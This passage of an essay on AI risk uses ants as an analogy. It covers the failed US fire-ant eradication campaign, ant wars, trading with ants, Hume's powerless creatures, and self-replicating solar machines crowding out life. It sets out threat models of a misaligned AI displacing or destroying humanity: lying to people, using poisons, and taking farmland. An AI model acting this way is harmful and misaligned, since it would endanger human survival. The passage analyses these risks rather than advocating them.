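Schultheiss and colleagues cite a growing number of local studies that found alarming declines in insects, and they list habitat destruction, changing land use, invasive species and climate change among the causes. In *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022), an article about their count of the world's ants, they add chemicals to the list and warn that data on insects are scarce, so it's hard to say how ants as a whole are doing. Apart from insecticides, none of these causes involves anyone trying to kill insects.

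Ants may have survived because people don't want all the land ants live on, or because people couldn't get rid of them if they tried. The United States government tested the second explanation by trying to get rid of one species for about twenty years.

### The campaign against fire ants

The red imported fire ant reached Mobile, Alabama, by ship from South America, probably in the 1930s. It builds mounds in fields and lawns, and its workers swarm over anyone who disturbs one. Their stings burn but rarely kill. In 1957 Congress gave the US Department of Agriculture $2.4 million to begin a joint programme with the states to control and eradicate imported fire ants.

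The fire ant programme began with heptachlor and dieldrin, at two pounds per acre (Drees and Gold, *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant*, 2003). According to Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* (2013), heptachlor killed fire ants, but also quail, geese, dogs, cats and millions of fish. The disaster helped inspire Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned many Americans against the careless use of pesticides.

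The department then switched to mirex, which it dissolved in soybean oil and soaked into corn grits. Worker ants carried this bait back to the colony as food. The poison had to act slowly, or the workers would die before they could share it. Williams's *Development of Toxic Baits for the Control of the Imported Fire Ant* (1983) gives the department's standard that a good bait should kill fewer than 15% of the ants in the first day but more than 85% within two weeks. The department tested 7,110 chemicals and preparations over 23 years, and only mirex had this delayed effect across a hundredfold range of doses.

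Between 1962 and 1978, aircraft and ground crews spread mirex over about 47 million acres of land, or 140 million acres counting repeat treatments. Some of the aircraft were Second World War bombers. One day in October 1967, five of these bombers took off to drop mirex on Sarasota, Florida, and the nearby countryside.

Over roughly the same period, the ants spread from 26 million acres to more than 126 million, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official told Congress in a hearing printed as the House Committee on Agriculture's *Fire Ant Eradication Program* (1975). At the same hearing, an Agriculture Department official explained why the bait missed so many ants. A newly mated queen can land as far as 12 miles from her old mound, and for the next 15 to 18 days she has no workers out looking for food. The bait lasts only two or three days, so it can be gone before she has workers to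 find it.

People were also helping the ants spread. In *The Fire Ant Wars*, Joshua Buhs describes how the species took advantage of land that people had disturbed in the post-war South. Garden nurseries shipped queens hundreds of miles in the soil around plant roots. Some scientists suspected that the poison helped too, because it killed native ants that would have competed with fire ants for the cleared ground.

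Officials never agreed on whether the campaign had to fail. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1967 that eradication was infeasible, and inadvisable even if possible. The Agriculture Department replied that it had cleared two million acres of Georgia by 1969, and that three treatments within 10 to 15 months would work elsewhere if the EPA allowed them. The EPA answered that the department itself had set the limit of one treatment a year. In 1975 the department announced it was pulling out of what an official called "a hopeless battle". The EPA banned mirex a few years later because it lasted for years in the environment, poisoned crabs and shrimp, and might cause cancer in people.

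The biologist E. O. Wilson called the campaign against fire ants the "Vietnam of entomology". Funding figures in the hearing record add up to about $77 million from the federal government and $55 million from the states. The University of Mississippi (2004) later put the cost at $200 million, and Sanford Porter, who coordinated later work against the ants, told the Los Angeles Times for *Thinking Big Against Tiny Foe* that it was $500 million. Fire ants now occupy more than 325 million acres, according to eXtension's *Imported Fire Ant History*.

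The bombers, the expense and the failure all fit Wilson's comparison, but the campaign wasn't a war by most scholars' tests. Clausewitz held that merely enduring an attack is not making war, and the ants even carried the poison back to their mounds. They come closest to meeting the test of effective resistance, since a colony is organised to defend its mound before anyone attacks it. But the Correlates of War project also requires combat, and the ants never threatened the bombers. They did sting people who disturbed their mounds, but they would have done that without the campaign.

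The ants kept the land anyway. In the bargaining model's terms, they were too costly to remove, even though they never fought for the land, made a demand or knew that anyone wanted them gone. Drees and Gold write that by the mid-1980s officials had given up on eradication in the Southeast. The aim became preventing the problems that fire ants cause in particular places, such as lawns and electrical equipment.

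This also qualifies Goldstein's remark that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills. Destroying one anthill takes almost no effort, but destroying every colony of a species across 126 million acres was too expensive for the richest country in the world. An AI might likewise kill any particular group of people easily but need a lot of resources to hunt down everyone.

Humans probably couldn't rely on this as much as fire ants can. If treatment stops, an area can have more fire ants than before within a year or two, whereas a human population that lost 95% of its people would need generations to recover. The Americans also held back partly because mirex was harming things they cared about, including their own health. An AI that ran on machines and didn't care about killing crabs and shrimp or causing cancer could use poisons that people would never consider.

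### The Emu War

In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were eating crops in Western Australia. A group of farmers who had served as soldiers had asked the government for help, and the army sent a few men under Major Meredith. Within a week they had used 2,500 rounds, a quarter of their ammunition, to kill 200 emus, according to the historian Murray Johnson, whom Scientific American quotes in *The Great Emu War*. Meredith later claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds per bird. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* reports that so neat a figure drew doubts.

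Newspapers called the campaign against the emus a war, but even politicians at the time treated the name as a joke. When one asked whether those taking part would get a medal, another replied that it should go to the emus. Only the attackers could have known about it, but by Zweibelson's standard their knowledge would be enough to make it a real war, which seems wrong.

The government then went back to paying a bounty for each emu killed. Forces News reports that it paid 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The bounty hunters killed far more birds than the army had, but their hunting isn't known as a war.

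### Wars between ants

Ants do fight one another, and MacQueen and Slee (2022) argue in *War as a system in nature* that this is literally war. They define war as "mass, organized, mutual, and lethal conflict between communities", drawing on work on human wars by the historian Margaret MacMillan and other scholars.

One example is the weaver ant, which lives in tropical treetops in colonies of up to half a million. Older workers patrol the colony's border. If ants from a neighbouring colony cross it, the guards release a chemical alarm, and defenders rush out of the nest and spray the invaders with acid. Around San Diego, two huge colonies of Argentine ants have been fighting along a front several miles long, and researchers estimated that more than 15 million workers died there in six months.

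Some ant colonies avoid fighting by first comparing their strength. *From Ant Wars to Human Wars*, by MacQueen and Slee, describes how honeypot ants in the southern United States settle disputes over food with "tournaments" that can last for days. Hundreds of ants pair off and push and posture for up to half a minute at a time, with little or no serious violence, which lets each colony gauge the other's size. But if one colony outnumbers the other by ten to one or more, it may invade, destroy the weaker colony and carry off its young. Honeypot ants therefore get something like the benefit of a bargain only when the two sides are fairly equal.

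Ants don't plan any of this. MacQueen and Slee think evolution gave ants the same strategies that governments arrive at by deliberation. They estimate that ants have been at war for perhaps 60 million years, 5,000 times as long as humans have. Wilson thought ants were a very poor example for people. The trade magazine PCT reported that he told an audience of pest controllers that ants would end the world in a week if they had nuclear weapons.

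At the front near San Diego, two organised sides of ants are killing each other in the millions over territory. If people were doing the same, we would call it a war without first asking what they thought they were doing. Zweibelson would object that ants can't be at war because they have no idea of war, but that objection is hard to maintain in this case.

Ants at war have an opponent they can hurt and that can hurt them. MacQueen and Slee don't count it as war when army ants swarm through a forest eating other insects, because the prey can't fight back in kind. They do count it when army ants attack leafcutter ants, a different species whose largest workers fight back. So the two sides need not be closely related, but they have to be similar enough to hurt each other. By the same reasoning, people who spray insecticide on a field aren't at war with the insects there.

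MacQueen and Slee point out that people readily use the word "war" for fights with imaginary aliens, and give *The War of the Worlds* as an example. The example is awkward because Wells's soldier denies that the Martian invasion is a war, for much the same reasons that MacQueen and Slee give for not counting a hunt as war.

Ant wars therefore suggest that a gap in understanding wouldn't rule out a war with an AI. If creatures that understand nothing about war can fight one, people could fight an AI whose plans they couldn't follow, provided they could do it some damage. But the evidence is limited, because neither colony in an ant war understands more than the other, so neither can exploit the other's ignorance.

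### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans and so let them live, a common answer is that "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, asks why we don't. People who give this answer seem to assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could take whatever we wanted from them, and Grace thinks both assumptions are wrong.

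Ants could do much useful work for humans. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, check inside walls for smoke or leaks, and carry glue into small cracks. They could also leave our kitchens. Humans can't get any of this by force, because killing ants doesn't get the work done.

They would also be cheap. Grace estimates the cost of a million ants as follows:

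1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food.
2. That much sugar costs about $3. Paying the ants more than they need to survive might bring the price to $5 a day.
3. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, which means moving some 70 grams a day.
4. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that.

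The ants could therefore clean the cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Cleaning pipes and skyscrapers should be even more profitable, because these jobs are much harder for people but not much harder for ants.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return, and ants may lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise for even five minutes. An AI, by contrast, can talk to people. It might have many ideas that we couldn't grasp, but a deal can be useful without them. For example, ants and homeowners would both benefit a lot from a deal as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you."

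Grace accepts that the comparison is less favourable to humans in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. But an AI could become very powerful before then, and people might remain useful to it for some time. Grace also accepts that being unable to communicate is one way of being useless, so our treatment of ants might still show how the powerful treat the useless. But even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way if someone can ask it to.

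Readers who commented on the essay raised several objections, including that talking to ants wouldn't be enough for trade. An ant that understood the request to leave the house might be back within a week, and cleaning a room takes more flexibility than ants have. People can already communicate with ants a little, through chemicals, and mostly use this to trick them into eating poison, as in the mirex campaign. A mind that understood people well enough to trade with them could also deceive them.

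Another objection comes from animals that people understand fairly well. Beekeepers give bees shelter and take their honey, which resembles trade, but they also breed the bees they want, move the hives, calm the bees with smoke, often replace the honey with cheap syrup, and kill queens that don't suit them. A dog may get a treat for obeying, but its owner decides whether it breeds and may kill it if it bites someone. Chimpanzees can learn about payment and exchange, yet nobody hires them, because their work wouldn't be worth the expense of keeping them and the risk of an attack. People have also enslaved other people, even though they could talk to them.

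These cases show that communication makes trade possible but doesn't ensure that trade is the stronger side's best option. Whether the stronger side trades, takes control or does without the weaker side's help depends on which takes the least effort. The example of bees is only partly reassuring for humans, since people keep bees alive in large numbers, but few of us would want to live like a bee in a commercial hive.

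The strongest objection to Grace's argument is that an AI might gain more by replacing people than by trading with them. Economists note that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. An AI might hire people for the same reason. But people need food, land and energy that the AI could use for something else. If the land that feeds one person could hold machines that did more work than that person, the AI would gain by replacing them. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use people as a source of power. One commenter noted that real machines wouldn't pay people to pedal generators. Even if the two could communicate, there are much more efficient ways to make electricity.

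Grace is therefore right that we can't infer from our dealings with ants that an AI would have no reason to trade with us. We also can't infer from them that such trade would last once the AI had a better use for the resources people live on.

### Hume's creatures without resentment

The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures that are a much closer analogy than ants for humans facing a superintelligence. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he described a species that lived among people and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment, however badly they treated it.

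Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require us to give creatures much weaker than us "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice in the strict sense. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us. He reasoned that people follow rules of justice and property because the rules are useful to everyone who follows them, and the stronger of two such unequal parties would gain nothing from them.

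Hume's creatures can reason, so presumably people could talk to them. If Hume is right, being able to communicate isn't enough to win fair terms from a stronger side. The weaker side must also be able to make the stronger one worse off for treating it badly. That is close to what Grace's critics concluded from bees and dogs, and to what the bargaining model implies about a side that can't win a fight or do any damage while losing one.

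Hume described the relationship as absolute command on one side and servile obedience on the other, not as a war. Many philosophers reject his moral conclusion because they think a creature that can reason or suffer has a claim to justice however weak it is. But their objection is about what the strong ought to do. Hume could still be right that only compassion would restrain them, and a misaligned AI might have none.

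Hume said that people stand in this position towards animals. He then gave two cases in which people had wrongly believed they stood in it towards other people, or had tried to create it. Europeans in America, he wrote, were tempted to imagine they were that far above the native peoples, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many countries men had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women could usually overcome it. In both cases the stronger side had an interest in believing the gap was absolute. An AI might make the same mistake if it underestimated what people could still do to it, and people might then have to fight to prove it wrong.

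### Where the comparison breaks down

Humans differ from ants in ways that could affect how an AI treats them. One is that people build the AI, whereas ants had no part in designing the human brain. If they had, they might have made harming an ant painful to people, and builders would take care to avoid it. Conitzer's thought experiment shows how hard it would be for ants to choose good instructions. People at least have the opportunity to try, but it will help them only if they learn to give an AI the goals they intend.

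People can also talk to an AI, and an AI trained on human writing would know far more about people than any biologist knows about ants. It could warn people to get out of the way, make them an offer, or lie to them. They could ask it to stop, threaten it, or offer it something.

A third difference is that humans, unlike ants, could build a rival to the AI. People who had built one superintelligence might build another with different goals. That would make them more dangerous to the first AI than ants are to people, and might give it a reason to attack them that people never have when they flatten an ants' nest.

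Other differences favour the ants. They can live in a crack in the pavement and feed on crumbs, so people rarely take everything an ant population needs, even in a city. A human population needs farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, which an AI might use up or ruin without noticing the people who depended on them.

Of the three claims people make with the ant comparison, the one that holds up best is that an AI wouldn't need to hate humans to destroy them. Builders have nothing against ants, and people have harmed insects across much of the world by clearing land for other purposes. By contrast, the Agriculture Department wanted to eradicate fire ants and failed.

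The comparison with ants gives the least support to the claim that humans couldn't understand what was happening. Ants fight wars without understanding them, and people, unlike ants, can ask questions, study an opponent and compare what they learn.

The claim that humans couldn't resist an AI bears most directly on whether there would be a war. Ants on a building site can't resist, but humans may not be as helpless, since they have weapons, control the power stations and could build another AI. Helplessness also doesn't always lead to extinction. The fire ants survived the bombers because clearing them from the South would have cost more than Americans were willing to pay. Human survival could similarly depend on how much of the Earth the AI's goal required and how easily it could remove the people living there.

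## How machines that run on sunlight could displace living nature

How much of the Earth an AI would take depends largely on where it gets its energy. Sunlight is by far the largest supply on the planet, but each square metre receives only a little of it. An AI that ran on sunlight and kept wanting more would therefore need more and more land, and could end up taking the ground that plants grow on:

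1. The AI controls machines that can dig up raw materials, make solar collectors and build more machines like themselves.
2. It uses part of the electricity to build more collectors, which supply more electricity.
3. The area under collectors keeps doubling. It covers deserts first, then farmland and forests, then the sea.
4. Plants and algae under the collectors get no light and die.
5. The animals and people that feed on them starve.

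None of these steps requires the AI to attack anyone, or even to want living things gone.

### From artificial leaves to solar farms

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described an early version of this scenario in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building machines molecule by molecule. He warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could outcompete real ones, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". He also imagined artificial bacteria that could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This second scenario, known as "grey goo", became more famous.

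In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-replicating machines could spread. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating an ecosystem. In his main scenario, the machines get both their carbon and their energy from eating living things, so they don't need sunlight. If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing slowed the process, the descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

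Freitas also considered tiny solar-powered machines, which are closer to Drexler's leaves. These "gray lichens" would grow over bare rock and soil and build themselves from silicon, aluminium and other common elements. If they covered all land and captured 30% of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would collect about 6,000 terawatts. In 2.6 years they would weigh as much as all life on Earth, and the top centimetre of the continents would consist of machines.

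Freitas thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build machines like these by accident. Drexler also tried to calm the fear he had started. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories need not be able to move around, live off natural resources or copy themselves. These arguments are reassuring about accidents, but much less about an AI that builds such machines on purpose.

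The machines could also be much larger. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed "auxons", a colony of specialised machines that would use sunlight, dirt and air to extend a field of solar cells and build more auxons. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the idea to the physicist Freeman Dyson's earlier suggestion of rock-eating machines in the desert. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes a system covering 10 million square kilometres, about the area of the United States, and gives a development cost of $1 billion to $100 billion. The later Sahara Solar Breeder Project was less ambitious. Its factories would refine desert sand into silicon for solar panels, which would power more factories (Welsh 2010, *The 2 Ingredients for Self-Replicating Solar Power*).

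Both projects were meant to supply humanity with cheap electricity. The plans matter here because they need no molecule-sized machines, only factories that can make all of their own parts. Nobody has built such a system yet.

Writers on AI risk have since imagined a superintelligence controlling such machines. MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, says that people need air, sunlight and water, among other things, and that an AI could use these for almost any other goal. It says an AI that built self-replicating machinery fast enough could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which a superintelligence boils the oceans to cool its machines. In an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the story's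 particular technologies speculative and refer readers to Freitas's paper.

Bardi, writing with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, expects ordinary competition for land rather than the goo or the boiling oceans. He starts from a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* into one flask with the same food, and one died out. Bardi thinks people would have no chance in a fight against robots, but he doesn't expect the AIs to start one. They would put solar panels on cropland, and humans would be "paneled out". At the extreme, a shell of silicon would cover the Earth and nothing biological could survive.

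Gause's result applies only to species that depend on the same limited resource, and one can displace the other without intending to. Bardi draws the same lesson from the Neanderthals. He thinks our ancestors left them no room to live rather than exterminating them. Archaeologists still argue about why the Neanderthals disappeared, so Gause's experiment is the better evidence.

### The energy budget

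A terawatt is a trillion watts, roughly the output of a thousand large power stations. The table compares the main flows of energy.

| Flow of energy | Terawatts |
|---|---|
| Sunlight arriving at the Earth | 175,000 |
| Sunlight reaching the surface, land and sea | about 87,000 |
| Sunlight reaching land | about 25,000 |
| Electricity from 20% efficient panels over all land | about 5,000 |
| Net primary production | about 140 |
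| All human energy use | about 20 |
| Food for eight billion people | about 1 |
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.055 |

Freitas gives the first figure, for a planet without clouds. Clouds and air block about half of that light, leaving an average of roughly 170 watts per square metre at the ground, including nights and winters. Multiplying this average by the Earth's total area and by its land area gives the next two rows.

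*Net primary production* is the energy that plants and other photosynthesisers store each year after meeting their own needs, and nearly all life feeds on it. The figure of 140 terawatts also comes from Freitas. His estimates of how fast carbon builds up in living things on land and at sea put nearly half of it in the oceans. He put human energy use at about 10 terawatts in 2000, and it is now closer to 20. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day runs on about 120 watts, so food for eight billion people comes to just under a terawatt.

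Life on Earth stores less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the surface, and people eat less than 1% of what life stores. So there is far more energy than people need, but they could run out of area, because crops and panels can't use the same light. An auxon system covering 10 million square kilometres, or 7% of the land, would yield about 340 terawatts with 20% efficient panels, which is 17 times what people use today.

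### Leaves against solar cells

In 2011 a group of 18 biologists, chemists and physicists compared plants with solar cells in the journal *Science*. A leaf stores energy in sugar, while a solar cell produces electricity that has to be used at once. To make the comparison fair, the group paired the cells with equipment that stores the energy as hydrogen by splitting water. WashU's *Turning plants into power houses* reports that over a year, the cells and their equipment stored about 10% of the energy in sunlight, while crops typically store about 1% and the best crops 2% to 4%.

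Plants waste much of the light they absorb. A solar cell that gets twice as much light produces twice as much electricity, but a leaf reaches its limit early in the day. In full sun it may have to shed up to 80% of the energy it absorbs to avoid damage. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide is also slow and sometimes captures oxygen instead, which the plant then spends energy to undo.

Robert Blankenship, who led the comparison, suggested that a plant may absorb more light than it can use because this keeps the light from its neighbours. If so, plants have long been shading one another out, and a field of solar panels would shade them out more thoroughly.

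The comparison leaves out most of what a plant does besides collecting energy. As Scientific American's *Plants versus Photovoltaics* points out, a leaf repairs itself as it works and takes carbon dioxide straight from the air, where it is scarce. No artificial system could do either as well. The comparison also leaves out the land and water each method needs, the waste it produces and its effect on food supplies.

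Reproduction is the most important ability that today's solar panels lack compared with the machines in Drexler's warning. A dandelion makes more dandelions out of air, water and soil. A solar panel can be twenty times as efficient as the dandelion, but it can't spread without a mine, a glassworks, a silicon refinery and a truck. To crowd out real plants, machines would need both efficient leaves and the ability to make everything those leaves are made of. The auxon proposal is therefore closer to Drexler's scenario than any solar farm in operation.

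### A growth example

According to the news site ECOticias, the International Energy Agency says that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and could use about 950 by 2030. The 2025 figure is an average of about 0.055 terawatts. Solar panels covering all land would yield about 5,000 terawatts, or some 90,000 times as much. Data centres' electricity use would have to double about 16.5 times to reach that level.

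The IEA's projection amounts to a doubling every 5.15 years. The table shows how long growth would take at that pace and at one doubling a year, if the panels powered only data centres.

| Share of land under panels | Power in terawatts | Doublings from 2025 | Years at the IEA's pace | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9.8 | 51 | 10 |
| 10% | 500 | 13.2 | 68 | 13 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 15.5 | 80 | 15 |
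| 100% | 5,000 | 16.5 | 85 | 16 |

This arithmetic is not a forecast. The IEA's projection stops at 2030, most data centres don't run on sunlight, and they exist because people pay for what they do. No industry has kept doubling until it covered a continent. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, questions a similar leap from AI that automates its own research to swarms of solar collectors around the Sun within a few years. Someone would still have to build those collectors.

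Even so, the table shows how late the trouble would become obvious. When the panels covered 1% of the land, they would already supply more than twice the energy that humanity uses today, and most people would never have seen one. Covering the other 99% would take another 34 years at the slower pace and less than seven at the faster one, and half the land would be covered in the last doubling.

Physics sets a limit on how short the doubling time can be. A collector that puts all its output into building a copy of itself needs a time of

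(mass per square metre × energy to build each kilogram) ÷ (power per square metre).

Suppose a solar panel weighs 10 kilograms per square metre and takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to build, Freitas's figure for molecular manufacturing. At 20% efficiency, it yields an average of 34 watts per square metre, enough to build a copy of itself in 340 days. Panels could therefore double every year, but only if nearly all their electricity went into making more panels. An AI that also used some of it for computing would have to grow more slowly or build lighter panels.

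Lighter solar collectors could copy themselves much faster, because there is less to build behind each patch of surface. Freitas calculates that solar-powered specks with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre could do so in 3 to 15 hours. If still smaller ones floated in the air as "gray dust", the descendants of one speck could block out the Sun in two days. Instruments could detect the dust once it blocked 1% of the light, but complete darkness would follow three and a half hours later. The specks would then shade one another and could no longer grow exponentially in number. Ordinary panels would reach the same limit once they ran out of land.

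Freitas thought people could cope even with the dust. He proposed releasing 88 kilograms of tiny robots from each of a million sites. The robots would carry fine nets and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. But his defences depend on the defenders having technology as good as the attackers' and preparing in advance, and people might not manage either against a superintelligence.

### Heat limits

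Freitas's main argument that people would get a warning concerns heat. Machines that take living things apart release energy, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. The Earth radiates more as it gets hotter, according to

P = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴,

where P is the power radiated, R the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature in kelvins, σ a physical constant and ε a number close to 1 that describes how well the surface radiates. In Freitas's simplified model, which ignores greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the Earth at 281 kelvins (8°C). If the machines give off extra heat, T rises until the Earth radiates that as well.

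Machines that kept the warming to 4°C could give off no more than about 10,000 terawatts of heat, because that is how much more the Earth radiates at 285 kelvins than at 281. This limit is 500 times all human energy use today. If converting each kilogram of the biosphere took 100 megajoules, the machines would need about 20 months to convert the last half of it.

| Warming | Extra heat in terawatts | Time for the last half of the biosphere |
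|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 10,000 | 20 months |
| 19°C | about 52,000 | 4 months |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 370,000 | about 2 weeks |

Faster machines would therefore be easier to notice, and slower ones would give people time to respond. Freitas recommended that satellites watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. The limit depends heavily on the machines' efficiency. Drexler thought machines could in theory waste a thousand times less energy, though Freitas knew of no design that could. Such machines could finish in under half an hour without boiling any water.

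These limits hardly apply to solar panels, because the sunlight that falls on a field turns into heat whether or not it runs a computer first. But panels change how much light the ground reflects. If land now reflects a quarter of its sunlight and panels reflected only a tenth, covering all land with them would add about 7 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet. That is about twice the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, enough to change the climate severely but not to boil the oceans.

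An AI that needed more power than sunlight could supply and turned to nuclear fusion would heat the planet directly. By Freitas's formula, 5,000 terawatts of fusion power would warm the Earth by about 2°C, and 80,000 terawatts would warm it by 28°C. The boiling oceans in Yudkowsky and Soares's story fit this kind of future, because boiling away all seawater takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, and solar panels covering every continent would need more than 20,000 years to collect that much.

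### Where people would be hurt first

People would probably feel the loss of farmland first. Solar panels and many crops both do best on flat, sunny, accessible land. Farms and pastures cover about a third of all land, so panels would spread onto them well before covering all of it.

Companies run by AI might acquire their first fields by buying them. A hectare completely covered in 20% efficient solar panels would produce about 3 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $150,000 at five cents each, while a hectare of wheat brings in about $1,000. Panels cost far more than seed, and electricity would get cheaper as more panels were installed, but these companies could outbid most farmers for a long time. Food would become more expensive, and the poorest people would go hungry first. A government could forbid the sales if it could still enforce its laws.

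The damage would spread to the climate next. Dark panels would warm the land and change the rainfall, and forests cleared to make room for them would release their carbon. Farms a thousand miles away could fail as a result.

In a world without plants, people would starve long before they ran short of oxygen. Freitas calculates that burning a quantity of sugar equal in mass to the whole biosphere would use up only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

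An AI might also want living things as fuel. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, which gives the figure from memory without rechecking it, burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Freitas's figures give the same ratio for land. But burning yields this energy only once, while a 20% efficient panel on the same square metre would collect as much in about five weeks and then keep collecting. An AI in no great hurry would therefore gain more by clearing a forest for panels than by burning it for fuel.

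### Reasons the machines might stop short

Bardi thinks AIs would leave much of the Earth alone, for two reasons. The first is that solar panels work poorly in some places that suit people. Clouds cut the panels' output by 40% to 60% in tropical rainforests, and snow and low sun reduce it in the far north. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for humans. He compares the boundary to the treeline on a mountain, above which grass survives because trees can't grow there.

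The comparison exaggerates the panels' weakness. Trees can't live above the treeline, but a panel still works under heavy cloud. Even at half its output, it would capture about ten times as much of the available sunlight as a typical crop. Bardi accepts that an AI that had filled the deserts with panels could move on to the valleys. The boundary would therefore hold only if the AI had a better use for its materials.

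Bardi's second reason is that an AI would do better to collect sunlight in space than on the ground. A panel in space near the Earth receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best places on the ground average about 200. Bardi estimates the real advantage at ten to fifteen times. Engineers would have to protect the chips from radiation and shed heat without air or water, but he thinks both problems can be solved.

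Energy on Earth would still be useful to an AI that could get better energy in space. *Transcript* records Yudkowsky being asked on a podcast why an AI wouldn't just fly away and leave people alone. He replied that it could if it wanted to, but he thought it could start colonising the universe slightly earlier by first using up the energy on the Earth's surface. The first rockets and space panels would have to be built in factories on Earth, which would need power before the panels in orbit could supply any.

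Machines in space could also darken the Earth without landing on it. A *Dyson shell* is a hypothetical swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of that light, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI would therefore lose very little energy by leaving a gap for the Earth, but it would have to do so deliberately.

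Materials are a more definite limit. At 10 kilograms per square metre, panels over all land would weigh about 1.5 trillion tonnes, nearly a third of Freitas's estimate for the mass of all living things. Silicon and aluminium are plentiful, making up more than a third of the Earth's crust. Bardi is more concerned about the copper, gold, tantalum and gallium used in chips and wiring. For the tiny machines, Freitas found that the designs of his day used so much sulphur, compared with what living things contain, that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A shortage of one element usually slows growth or forces a redesign, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at redesigning.

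The British scientist James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, gave a more hopeful reason in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings far more intelligent than people to take over, but thought they would need a cool planet as much as we do. Plants and algae help cool the Earth by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, so the machines would have a reason to preserve living nature.

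Lovelock's argument works best for machines like today's, which run better when cool and fail if they get much hotter than boiling water. It is weaker for machines made of tougher materials. Freitas thought sapphire machines might keep working at well over 1,000°C. A superintelligence could also cool the planet in other ways, such as with mirrors in orbit. And the Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years, so an AI with shorter-term plans might not care about long-term cooling. Even if Lovelock was right, his argument gives machines a reason to keep forests and plankton but not people, because an ocean full of algae would cool the Earth just as well without humans.

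Bardi has a similar hope. He suggests that living cells may remain the best way to make some organic compounds, so AIs might stabilize the climate to protect the supply. This too would protect the useful organisms first.

The last doubt is whether a smarter system would keep seeking more energy. A human brain runs on only about 20 watts, and engineers keep finding ways to do the same computation with less electricity. A superintelligence might also depend on something that people neither need nor know about, just as people use oil and uranium, which ants have no use for.

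Computers have become vastly more efficient, but so far data centres have only used more electricity, because people found more for computers to do. Humans also moved on to fuels that ants can't use, but destroyed many anthills to extract them. Unknown physics might provide energy without harming living things, but there is no evidence for it, and using it could just as easily do more damage than using sunlight and coal.

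More intelligence doesn't require more energy, but an AI with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, would still have a use for solar panels on every field on Earth. However little electricity each theorem took, more electricity would let it prove more theorems.

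## Whether incompatible goals force a fight to the death

An AI that wanted solar panels on every field would be in conflict with people who needed some of those fields for food. But people often settle disputes without getting everything they want, so the second argument needs a stronger kind of conflict. Two goals are *incompatible* in this sense if no division of the resource gives both sides what they need. For example, two farmers who each want a whole river can share it if each can manage on half the water, but not if each would lose the harvest with less than 60%.

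### When no division will do

What humans cannot do without is their *survival share*, s, the smallest part of the contested resource on which they can stay alive. In the bargaining model, an AI that would win a war with probability p, and would lose c_A by fighting it, concedes at most 1 − p + c_A. A deal that keeps humans alive therefore exists only if

s ≤ 1 − p + c_A.

If p is 0.999 and c_A is 0.0005, the right-hand side is 0.0015, and no such deal exists for any s above that.

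The size of s depends on how people get their food. The table gives rough values of s for feeding eight billion people if the two sides divide the Earth's land.

| Source of food | Land per person (square metres) | Survival share | Would the AI concede it at 0.0015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's farms and pastures | about 6,000 | 0.33 | No |
| Crops that store 1% of sunlight, with nothing wasted | 70 | 0.004 | No |
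| Food made from solar electricity without any losses | 3.5 | 0.0002 | Yes |

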